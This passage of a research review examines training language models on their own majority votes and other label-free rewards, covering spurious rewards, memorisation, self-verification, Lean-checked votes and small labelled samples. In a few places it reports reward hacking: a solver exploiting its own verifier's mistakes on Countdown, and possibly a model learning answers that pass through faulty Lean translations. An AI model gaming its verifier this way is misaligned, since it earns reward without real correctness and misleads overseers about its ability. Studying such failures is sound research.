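The error rate of pseudo-labels is therefore a poor measure of their quality. Both versions with 20% of rewards flipped have a reward accuracy of about 80%, but one gives the right direction and the other gives a mostly wrong one. After marking a sample of pseudo-labels against reference answers, it is worth checking whether the wrong ones share features such as length, format or the same final answer on different problems.

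Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that the error rate matters, although they conclude that only error coherence, their term for this alignment, does. When errors follow the length rule, raising the error rate from 10% to 30% turns a fairly good update into one that points slightly the wrong way. Alignment alone doesn't predict the damage, because the size of the errors and how directly they oppose the reference update also matter. The reward model's errors were more closely aligned than those from flipping 20% of labels by length (0.054 against 0.043), yet its cosine was 0.98, compared with 0.29 for the flipped labels.

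The learned reward model falls slightly but measurably short, with a 95% interval of 0.974 to 0.991. The shortfall comes from biases that affect its scores on every problem, such as scoring confident answers higher. Self-certainty used directly as a reward varied much more, from 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.95 on Qwen3-4B-Base. Controlling for response length removed most of the shortfall on Qwen2.5-7B. All these values come from models that had not yet trained on the reward being measured, so they don't show what happens once a model learns to exploit it.

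### Where reference answers stay ahead

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, once with votes as labels and once with reference answers. After 20 steps of 256 problems each, they tested both models on MATH-500.

| Measure | Gain from votes | Gain from reference answers | Share recovered by votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single response | 23.7 points | 26.2 points | 90% |
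| Accuracy of a 64-sample vote | 2.5 points | 9.8 points | 26% |

Training on votes raised the accuracy of the 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on reference answers raised it to 84.5%. How close self-made labels come to reference answers therefore depends on the measure. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give its majority answer at the first attempt, as expected from sharpening.

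Sharpening doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66. Chance variation between samples would explain about five of these changes. Three other problems went from right to wrong. The model had not trained on the test problems (apart from one duplicate, which made little difference), so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

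If misdirection within each step caused the gap between the two models, larger batches should have reduced it. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close it after ten steps. Wilson and colleagues therefore measured the cosine between errors from different steps to check whether they share a direction. It averaged 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the reference updates. The errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but this was measured over only nine steps and doesn't explain the whole gap.

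Results from other papers vary widely. Wilson and colleagues compiled how much of the gain from training on reference answers was recovered by training without labels. For majority voting, the share ranged from 55%, in one of Shafayat and colleagues' runs on DAPO, to 111%, in Zuo and colleagues' work. The 111% is too favourable to majority voting, because Zuo and colleagues trained their model on the test problems, while the model trained on reference answers had not seen them in training.

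### Rewards that shouldn't work

A high recovery rate is convincing only if a useless reward would do much worse, and on some Qwen models a useless reward does not do much worse. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a range of rewards, including ones unrelated to correctness, and reported the gains on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy | Share of the gain from correct answers |
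|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points | 100% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 points | 93% |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 points | 83% |
| Random | 21.4 points | 74% |
| Correct format only | 13.8 points | 47% |

Training on majority-vote labels recovers 93% of the gain from training on reference answers, but training on random rewards recovers 74%, so most of the improvement doesn't require information about which responses are correct. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo2 models trained on random rewards improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

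One possible explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, both scored zero.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these problems when trained with correct rewards, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They also found that putting questions in the chat format used for training substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the model adapting to the format.

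Random rewards can affect a model partly because training caps how much each update may change a token's probability, typically at 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall by 20% but can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1. For such tokens, the cap therefore limits decreases but not increases. Random rewards push equally hard in both directions, so on balance the model's most likely tokens become even more likely. If those tokens belong to a memorised solution, accuracy rises.

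Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect is memorisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data absent from Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources and argues that this data is uncontaminated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards and found that they could bring out abilities the model already had, and it reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and caps, but concludes that test problems older than the model can make any reward look useful.

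These findings affect Wilson and colleagues' training runs more than their comparison of gradients. The comparison includes Llama models, and random rewards have no consistent direction in it. The training runs use a single Qwen3 model and MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in Qwen3. Wilson and colleagues checked their training problems for overlap with the test, but this can't show whether the test problems were in the model's pre-training data. They did no run with random rewards, so it is hard to know how much of the 90% recovery depended on the votes.

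Zuo and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 has the same weakness, since training on random rewards also raised that model's score on that test, by 21.4 points. Their results for other model families are better evidence that votes contribute to the gains. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, and Ministral-8B rose from 52.4% to 57.8%. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, random rewards had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B or made it worse.

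### Learning from whole solutions

A vote can also provide a training signal for each token, rather than just a 0 or 1 for each response. In CANON, the method in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026), the model answers each problem 32 times. A frozen copy of the model, given one response with the majority answer, then assigns probabilities to every token in all 32 responses. The model learns to match these probabilities without being given that response.

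To compare directly with reference answers, the researchers repeated the training but showed the frozen copy a response with the correct answer. They found this response by sampling up to 512 times. The table gives the single-response accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training on the test problems. AMC is a high-school competition.

| Problems | Before | Majority solution | Correct solution | Share recovered |
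|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 66.0% | 76.5% | 76.9% | 96% |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 44.6% | 48.0% | 78% |
| GPQA | 43.9% | 54.6% | 62.5% | 58% |

Before training, the majority answer was right on 57% of the AIME problems and 62% of the GPQA questions, yet the share recovered was higher on AIME. This again suggests that the error rate alone doesn't determine the share recovered, though AIME has only 30 problems. Training on correct solutions also has an unfair advantage here, because it can teach the model the answers to the test.

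Gkountouras and colleagues ran a control similar to a random reward, in which they gave the frozen copy a majority solution to a different problem. Accuracy still rose by almost four points on both AMC and GPQA, so over a third of CANON's gain on these tests doesn't depend on the vote for the problem being solved. Most of the rest came from the reasoning in the solution, since showing only the majority answer helped no more than showing a solution to a different problem.

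The method also worked outside the Qwen family. Across seven models and five sets of problems, accuracy rose in 34 of 35 cases. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-E4B rose from 28.4% to 43.9%. Without matching training runs on correct solutions, these results don't show how close the method comes to training on reference answers.

The change in accuracy on a problem still depended on whether its most common answer was right. Across 12 training runs, accuracy rose by 21.5 points on problems where the most common answer was right but had less than half the votes. It fell by 3.0 points where a wrong answer had at least half the votes, which happened in only 41 of 1,493 cases. Where a wrong answer led with less than half, accuracy rose by 2.6 points, as would be expected if training on the other problems helped with these.

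Gkountouras and colleagues also trained on 339 mathematics problems and tested on AIME 2024, which contains none of those problems. Training on majority solutions brought the model's single-response accuracy to 41.7%, compared with 42.4% for correct solutions and 39.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. But CANON's majority-vote accuracy ended below that of the untrained model. As in Wilson and colleagues' runs, the self-made labels looked better on single-response accuracy than on majority-vote accuracy.

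*Self-Verified Distillation* replaces the vote with the model's own judgement. For each question, the model writes eight solutions and checks whether each one answers the question, whether it contains errors of fact or logic, and whether it is completely correct. It repeats every check five times and trains only on solutions that pass every time.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | HMMT (a student competition) |
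|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Unfiltered solutions | 62.3% | 41.0% |
| Filtered by one simple correctness check | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Filtered by all three checks | 69.3% | 46.0% |

The full method raises scores by 8.4 points on average, and the abstract's figure of 16.7 points is the sum of the gains on the two tests. Training on solutions filtered by the model's own judgements worked better than training on unfiltered solutions, which in programming made the model worse than before. The experiments compare filters with each other and with the original model, but not with training on reference answers, so they can't show how much of the possible gain the filter achieved.

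### From a good update to collapse

Training on votes can end with the model answering 1 to every problem, which is surprising if votes and reference answers push it in almost the same direction. Wilson and colleagues may have stopped too early to see this. Their runs lasted 26 steps, or about 6,700 problems. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps of 16 problems, or about 6,400 to 9,600 problems. Wilson and colleagues' vote run already showed some warning signs. The gap between the vote reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, while it hardly changed in the run with reference answers. Entropy also rose sharply after step 15, and they do not analyse that stage, although their main comparison is at step 20.

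Batch size may contribute too. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the direction shared by the reference gradients starts to dominate at around 37 to 66 problems in a batch, depending on the model. Shafayat and colleagues used batches of only 16, so errors had less chance to cancel within a step. Errors could still cancel over successive steps, but only if they remained unrelated.

When a collapsed model answers 1 to everything, the vote rewards the same wrong answer on nearly every problem, so the errors reinforce each other much as they do under the length rule. A small preference for the same answer across problems could build up in this way over hundreds of steps, as that answer wins the vote on a few problems at first and then on more. The slight alignment between errors at different steps fits this explanation but is far from proving it. Measuring the alignment of errors throughout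 a run that collapses would test it directly.

Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when a model revisits the same problems, because errors on each problem can accumulate. Errors did persist when He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems with wrong majority answers. None of their runs on 32 problems collapsed, which seems to contradict this expectation, but training on the problems with wrong majority answers probably remained stable only because the training signal ran out.

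Shafayat and colleagues took pseudo-labels only from the original model to prevent collapse, but such labels deliver less of the reference update than the current model's majority votes. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the current model's responses with the original model's majority answers. These labels delivered 63% of the reference update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes, although the two were almost equally accurate (correct on 33% and 35% of problems, respectively).

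## How far can outside checks or a few labelled problems replace an answer key?

A model's votes can't show whether its errors have become correlated, because measuring that requires correct answers, but a full answer key may not be necessary. A program can check the answers to some problems directly, and for the rest, labelling a few hundred problems may be enough to correct a label-free estimate or stabilise training.

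### Testing an answer by running it

In the Countdown task, a model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. With the numbers 3, 7 and 50 and a target of 29, one solution is 50 − 3 × 7. A short program can evaluate the expression and confirm that it uses only the given numbers, even if nobody has solved the puzzle before. The second check is needed because a model could otherwise pass by writing 29.

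He et al. used Countdown to test whether a model can do this checking itself. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote solutions and judged each one correct or incorrect, and its verdict served as the reward. In comparison runs, the reward was either the average log-probability, which they call trajectory-level entropy, or the result of a program that evaluated the expression.

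On 1,000 other puzzles, both models became more accurate when trained with self-verification than with the log-probability reward. Reward accuracy fell around training step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the solver exploiting the verifier's mistakes. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the model's true success rate kept rising.

They interpret the recovery in reward accuracy as resistance to reward hacking. The rising success rate is better evidence for this, because reward accuracy can rise when the solver improves even if the verifier gets no better at finding mistakes. For example, if a verifier accepts every answer, its reward accuracy equals the solver's accuracy.

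The result also depended on the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

He et al. class self-verification as an external reward because checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one. But the model still did the checking, so the reward could change as the model changed. In the comparison run, a program checked the solutions, which was a true outside check and also needed no answer key. Where such a program exists, there is little reason to use the model's verdict.

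Unit tests for code are closer to a partial answer key, because somebody usually has to know the right output for each test input. They can also be too weak to catch incorrect programs, as Iyengar found with HumanEval, and training would then reward those programs.

### Votes propose an answer and Lean checks a proof

Some mathematical answers can be proved, even though most can't be tested by running them. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program checks every step. It can certify new results. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published an AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version checked in Lean.

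Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use Lean to check majority votes during training. For each problem, the method works as follows:

1. The model samples eight responses, and the majority vote selects one answer.
2. A 32-billion-parameter model translates the problem and this answer into a formal Lean statement, in up to eight versions.
3. A second model of the same size compares the versions with the original problem and selects one that matches it.
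4. A third model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which Lean checks.
5. If Lean accepts a proof, responses with the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. If not, a fallback reward applies.

One example problem is to find the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where x and y are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. A 72-billion-parameter model acting as judge assumed that x equals y and reached the wrong verdict. The Lean proof shows that the answer is 1,152, because the expression reaches that value when x is 8 and y is 6 and never exceeds it.

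Checking only the majority answer saves time, but the Lean process still adds about 200 seconds to a training step of about 100 seconds for a batch of 128 new problems. The system stores its results, so the added time falls as the same answers come up again.

### When there is no proof

The process can fail to prove a correct answer, either because the translation is wrong or because the prover doesn't find a proof in time. If no answer is proved, giving every response zero would leave the group without a training signal, and rewarding the majority answer would mean using ordinary majority voting again.

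The fallback, called ResZero, sets the majority answer aside and compares the remaining responses with each other. Let α be the majority's share of all responses. For each remaining response, z is the share of the other remaining responses with the same answer, and z̄ is the average of these values. The rewards are

remaining response: α(z − z̄) + cα²

majority response: −cα + cα²

The constant c is 0.01 in the main experiments. Under the fallback, the rewards in a group add up to zero.

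It favors some answers over others, which helps on problem C. Six responses share a wrong answer, so α is 0.6. Of the remaining four, three are correct. Each correct response matches two of the other three, so its z is 2/3, while the fourth response matches none and has a z of 0. The average z of these four is 0.5. Each correct response gets about 0.10, the fourth gets −0.30, and each majority response gets −0.002. Training therefore encourages the correct responses, which an ordinary vote would discourage.

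On problem B, the same rule does harm if the prover misses a proof. It sets aside the five correct responses and gives 0.10 to each of the three that share a wrong answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues describe failed translations as conservative errors because they lead to the fallback rather than to a false acceptance. But the fallback can still reward a wrong answer, as it does here.

### Results on three models

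Chen, Fu and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table gives their average accuracy on nine tests, five in mathematics and four in programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
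| Answers from the same large model | 35.1% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| JURY-RL | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reference answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

Training with JURY-RL came close to training with reference answers on all three models. The two tied overall for Qwen2.5-7B, but the model trained with reference answers did better on the five mathematics tests (48.4% against 46.9%) and the JURY-RL model did better on the other four tests. On the mathematics tests, JURY-RL gave every model a higher pass@k than reference answers did, for example 59.4% against 55.4% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with k between 4 and 16 depending on the test. This is encouraging because training on votes alone tends to lose a model's rarer correct answers.

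The method uses no reference answers, but it gets substantial help from other models. The models that translate, compare and prove are much larger than the models being trained, and two of them specialise in formal mathematics.

One of the paper's own comparisons makes differences of a few points hard to interpret. It tests a variant that gives responses matching the majority a reward of 1 whether or not Lean accepts a proof. By the paper's formula, this is the ordinary majority-vote reward. Yet the variant scored 28.3% with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 34.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, 4.4 and 7.3 points below the ordinary vote. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to rewarding answers that verification had failed to confirm. But if the two rewards are the same, the drop shows how much two training runs can differ, and for both models it is larger than JURY-RL's lead over majority voting, which is at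 most 2.8 points.

### What a proof leaves open

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the original question. If the translation of the maximum problem required only that the expression never exceed the proposed answer, Lean could accept a proof for 2,000 as well as for 1,152. Mathematicians can closely examine the formal statement of one famous conjecture, but doing so for thousands of automatic translations in a training run is impractical.

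On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed the whole process were correct, and 88.0% of correct answers passed. The large judge accepted 96.1% of correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

He and colleagues argue that a check on arithmetic, code or proofs stays equally reliable as a model improves. That is true of Lean itself, but JURY-RL's figures suggest it may not be true of the process around it. Over 400 steps of training Qwen2.5-7B, the share of problems with a correct majority answer rose from 50.9% to 67.9%, and the share with an accepted proof rose from 53.0% to 70.7%. The paper reports that precision stayed at around 85%. If it was 84.5% throughout, the process accepted about 17% of wrong majority answers at the start and 34% at the end. The model may have learned to give answers that benefit from faulty translations into Lean, or the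 problems it still gets wrong may be the hardest to translate.

Formal checks also cover more of some problem sets than others. The translator produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of the problems in MATH-500, but only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025. When translation fails, training depends on the fallback.

The process also checks only one answer per problem. On 5–9% of problems in the same run, the majority answer was wrong but at least one response was correct. Checking the two or three most common answers made almost no difference to final accuracy. When the majority answer was wrong, usually no response was correct, as on problem D.

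### How precise is a small labelled sample?

When no program can test the answers, people can still mark some of them. Suppose researchers choose 200 problems at random, obtain reference answers and mark one response to each. The 95% margin of error for accuracy p on n problems is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is 6.8 percentage points at an accuracy of 40% and 6.9 at 50%, so a measured accuracy of 40% is compatible with a true value from 33% to 47%. That is precise enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not a two-point gain from a verifier. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems.

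Once a problem has a reference answer, marking more responses to it takes little extra work. In a large set with equal numbers of problems like A, B, C and D, accuracy per problem would have a standard deviation of 0.29. Marking ten responses to each of 200 problems from that set would reduce the margin of error from 6.8 to about 4.0 points.

### Correcting the agreement rate

A labelled sample can also show how far a label-free signal is from the truth. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a large set of machine predictions. Applied to the agreement rate, their estimate of accuracy is

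(mean agreement on the unlabelled problems) − (mean of agreement minus accuracy on the labelled problems)

If mean agreement is 0.575 and the labelled sample shows that agreement is too high by 0.175 on average, the estimate is 0.40. The correction removes the bias however poor the signal is, though a poor signal makes the estimate less precise. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_f²/N)

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the difference between agreement and accuracy over the n labelled problems, and s_f is the standard deviation of agreement over the N unlabelled ones. When N is very large, the second term hardly matters, and 200 labelled problems with an s_d of 0.3 give a margin of about 4 points.

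That margin is much narrower than 7 points, but no better than the margin from marking ten responses to each problem and ignoring agreement. The correction improves on direct marking only if the differences vary less than the accuracies. This holds in the four-problem example, where the differences are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.4. Their standard deviation is 0.18, which gives a margin of 2.5 points.

*PPI++* (2023) multiplies the signal by a constant estimated from the data. The constant is close to zero when the signal is useless, so the estimate is essentially never worse than one from the labelled sample alone. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculate how much work such a signal saves when people compare translation systems. When unlabelled items far outnumber labelled ones, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the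 signal and the human scores.

The same calculation applies to a single model's accuracy. In the four-problem example, agreement and accuracy have a correlation of 0.87, so using agreement would reduce the number of labels needed by about 76%. About 50 labelled problems would then give the 4.0-point margin that otherwise requires 200. With a correlation of 0.3, the reduction would be only 9%.

This correlation is calculated across problems, so a signal that mainly reflects how easy a problem is, as likelihood often does, can still make an accuracy estimate more precise.

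To compare two models, Gao and colleagues use the correlation between differences in the signal and differences in the human scores. The signal must therefore track changes in accuracy, which label-free signals do unreliably during training. A correction measured earlier can be badly out of date. For example, after ideal sharpening on the four problems, agreement is 1.00. Subtracting the old bias of 0.175 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.825, but the true accuracy is 0.50. To update the correction, researchers can reuse the same labelled problems, but they have to mark the new model's responses.

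The labelled problems must also be kept out of the training data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method's validity depends on making the predictions independently of the data used for the estimate. If a model has learned the labelled answers, the bias measured on those problems will understate the bias on the others.

### When the labelled problems are easier

The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled problems come from the same distribution. Labelling a random sample ensures this, as long as someone can find the answer to every problem in the sample. If researchers label only the problems they can solve, those problems are likely to be easier than the rest.

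In an extreme case, every labelled problem is like A or B and every unlabelled problem is like C or D. Agreement equals accuracy on every labelled problem, so the measured bias and s_d are both 0. Mean agreement on the unlabelled problems is 0.50, so the corrected estimate is also 0.50, with a very narrow margin, but the true accuracy is 0.15. The margin doesn't include this error because it covers only random variation in the sample.

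Correcting a verifier's verdicts carries the same risk. If a labelled sample shows that the verifier accepts a share a of correct responses and a share b of wrong ones, then

accuracy = (share of all responses accepted − b) / (a − b)

The earlier verifier accepts 80% of correct responses, 30% of wrong ones and 50% overall, so the formula estimates the solver's accuracy as (0.5 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.40. Suppose the unlabelled problems are harder to judge, and the verifier accepts 40% of wrong responses there. If the solver's accuracy is still 40%, the verifier accepts 56% of all responses, and the formula, still using the 30% rate, gives 52%.

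*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluation can become biased when a judge performs unevenly across the test set, and offers a version of its method that allows for different performance on different kinds of output. Such a correction still needs some information about the judge's errors on each kind of output, and the hardest problems may have no labelled examples.

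### Using a few labels in training

A small labelled set can do more during training than show when to stop. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested what causes training on majority votes to collapse. Accuracy remained stable when they removed the problems whose majority answer was wrong, which suggests that wrong votes eventually do serious damage, even if their effects largely cancel in a single early update.

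They then asked which wrong votes are most worth correcting. Their score is the distance between the normalised rewards that the vote gives a group of responses and those the correct answer would give. In the four-problem example, the score is 0 for A and B, 6.0 for C and 3.2 for D. A label for C is the most valuable because it shifts the reward from the six wrong responses to the three correct ones, while a label for D only stops the vote from rewarding a wrong answer.

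Correcting the votes with the highest scores gave the largest gains. Correcting wrong votes chosen at random, or by how the answers were distributed, did not prevent collapse. Calculating the score requires the correct answer, so the researchers trained small classifiers on the problems labelled so far. The classifiers predict which votes are reliable and which of the others would have high scores. The method trains on the reliable votes, requests labels for the problems predicted to have high scores, and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of problems, it did better than majority voting alone and came much closer to the results of full supervision.

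*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed labelled set to choose unlabelled problems for training. During training, it tracks accuracy on the labelled problems and how often responses to each unlabelled problem match the majority answer. It then selects the unlabelled problems whose curves look most like the average labelled curve.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
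|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled problems, best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled problems | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, simply combined | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, chosen by TraPO | 42.6% |

A thousand labelled problems were worth slightly more than 45,000 unlabelled ones. Adding unlabelled problems helped much more when the labelled ones guided which were chosen.

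It is less clear why similar curves should indicate correct answers. Under ideal sharpening, agreement on problem B, where the majority answer is right, rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. On problem C, where the majority answer is wrong, it rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. The two curves are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 on the measure TraPO uses. The comparison may be more informative during the initial phase, when the model trains only on labelled problems, because no reward then pushes up agreement on a wrong answer.

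Training with TraPO on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems worked better than fully supervised training on 45,000 labelled ones. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports beating full supervision with 10% of the labels. Full supervision uses more correct answers, so these results probably reflect differences in the choice of problems or in training as well as the value of the labels. TraPO's main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also improved greatly with random rewards, so TraPO's results on it are weak evidence about other models.

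### From solved questions to unsolved ones

A random sample of unsolved questions can't be labelled, because no one knows the answers. Nie and colleagues therefore developed the verifiers for their UQ benchmark on questions with known answers: 500 from Humanity's Last Exam and 30 chosen in much the same way as the unsolved ones. The verifiers' accuracy followed a similar pattern on both sets.

The main verifier used OpenAI's o3 to check each answer in three ways. It inferred a question from the answer and compared it with the real one, looked for errors of fact and logic, and judged whether the answer was correct and complete. It repeated each check and accepted an answer only if every verdict was favourable. On Humanity's Last Exam, 31% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 34% of the correct answers. The most precise verifier tested combined o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and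 40% of the answers it accepted were correct. Making the checks stricter did not reliably help. Repeating them five times instead of three lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct to 26%.

Nie and colleagues then used the main verifier to check several models' answers to the 500 unsolved questions. It accepted at least one answer for 144 of the questions. By September 2025, people with relevant expertise, including some who had asked the questions, had checked 91 of the 144 and confirmed correct answers to ten, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references, which the verifier could not catch because it did not search the web.

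Ten out of 91 is 11%, well below the 31% measured on Humanity's Last Exam. The verifier could have judged the unsolved questions just as well, because fewer of the answers it was given may have been correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 13% of the answers were correct, and the verifier accepted about 11% of the wrong ones. If only 4% of the answers to the unsolved questions were correct, the same acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers would make 11% of the accepted answers correct. So even if a verifier's acceptance rates stay the same on harder questions, the answers it accepts will be less reliable when fewer of the answers it is given are correct.

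The 11% may also be too low. Nie and colleagues note that the checked answers are biased towards wrong ones, because proving an answer wrong is easier than proving it right.

Comparisons between models are no more reliable. Nie and colleagues used six verifiers of different strength to rank models on Humanity's Last Exam, and the order changed unpredictably from one verifier to another. The strongest verifier gave the same order as the answer key, but they needed the answer key to know which verifier to trust. For the unsolved questions, they therefore rank models by the number of answers that people have confirmed.
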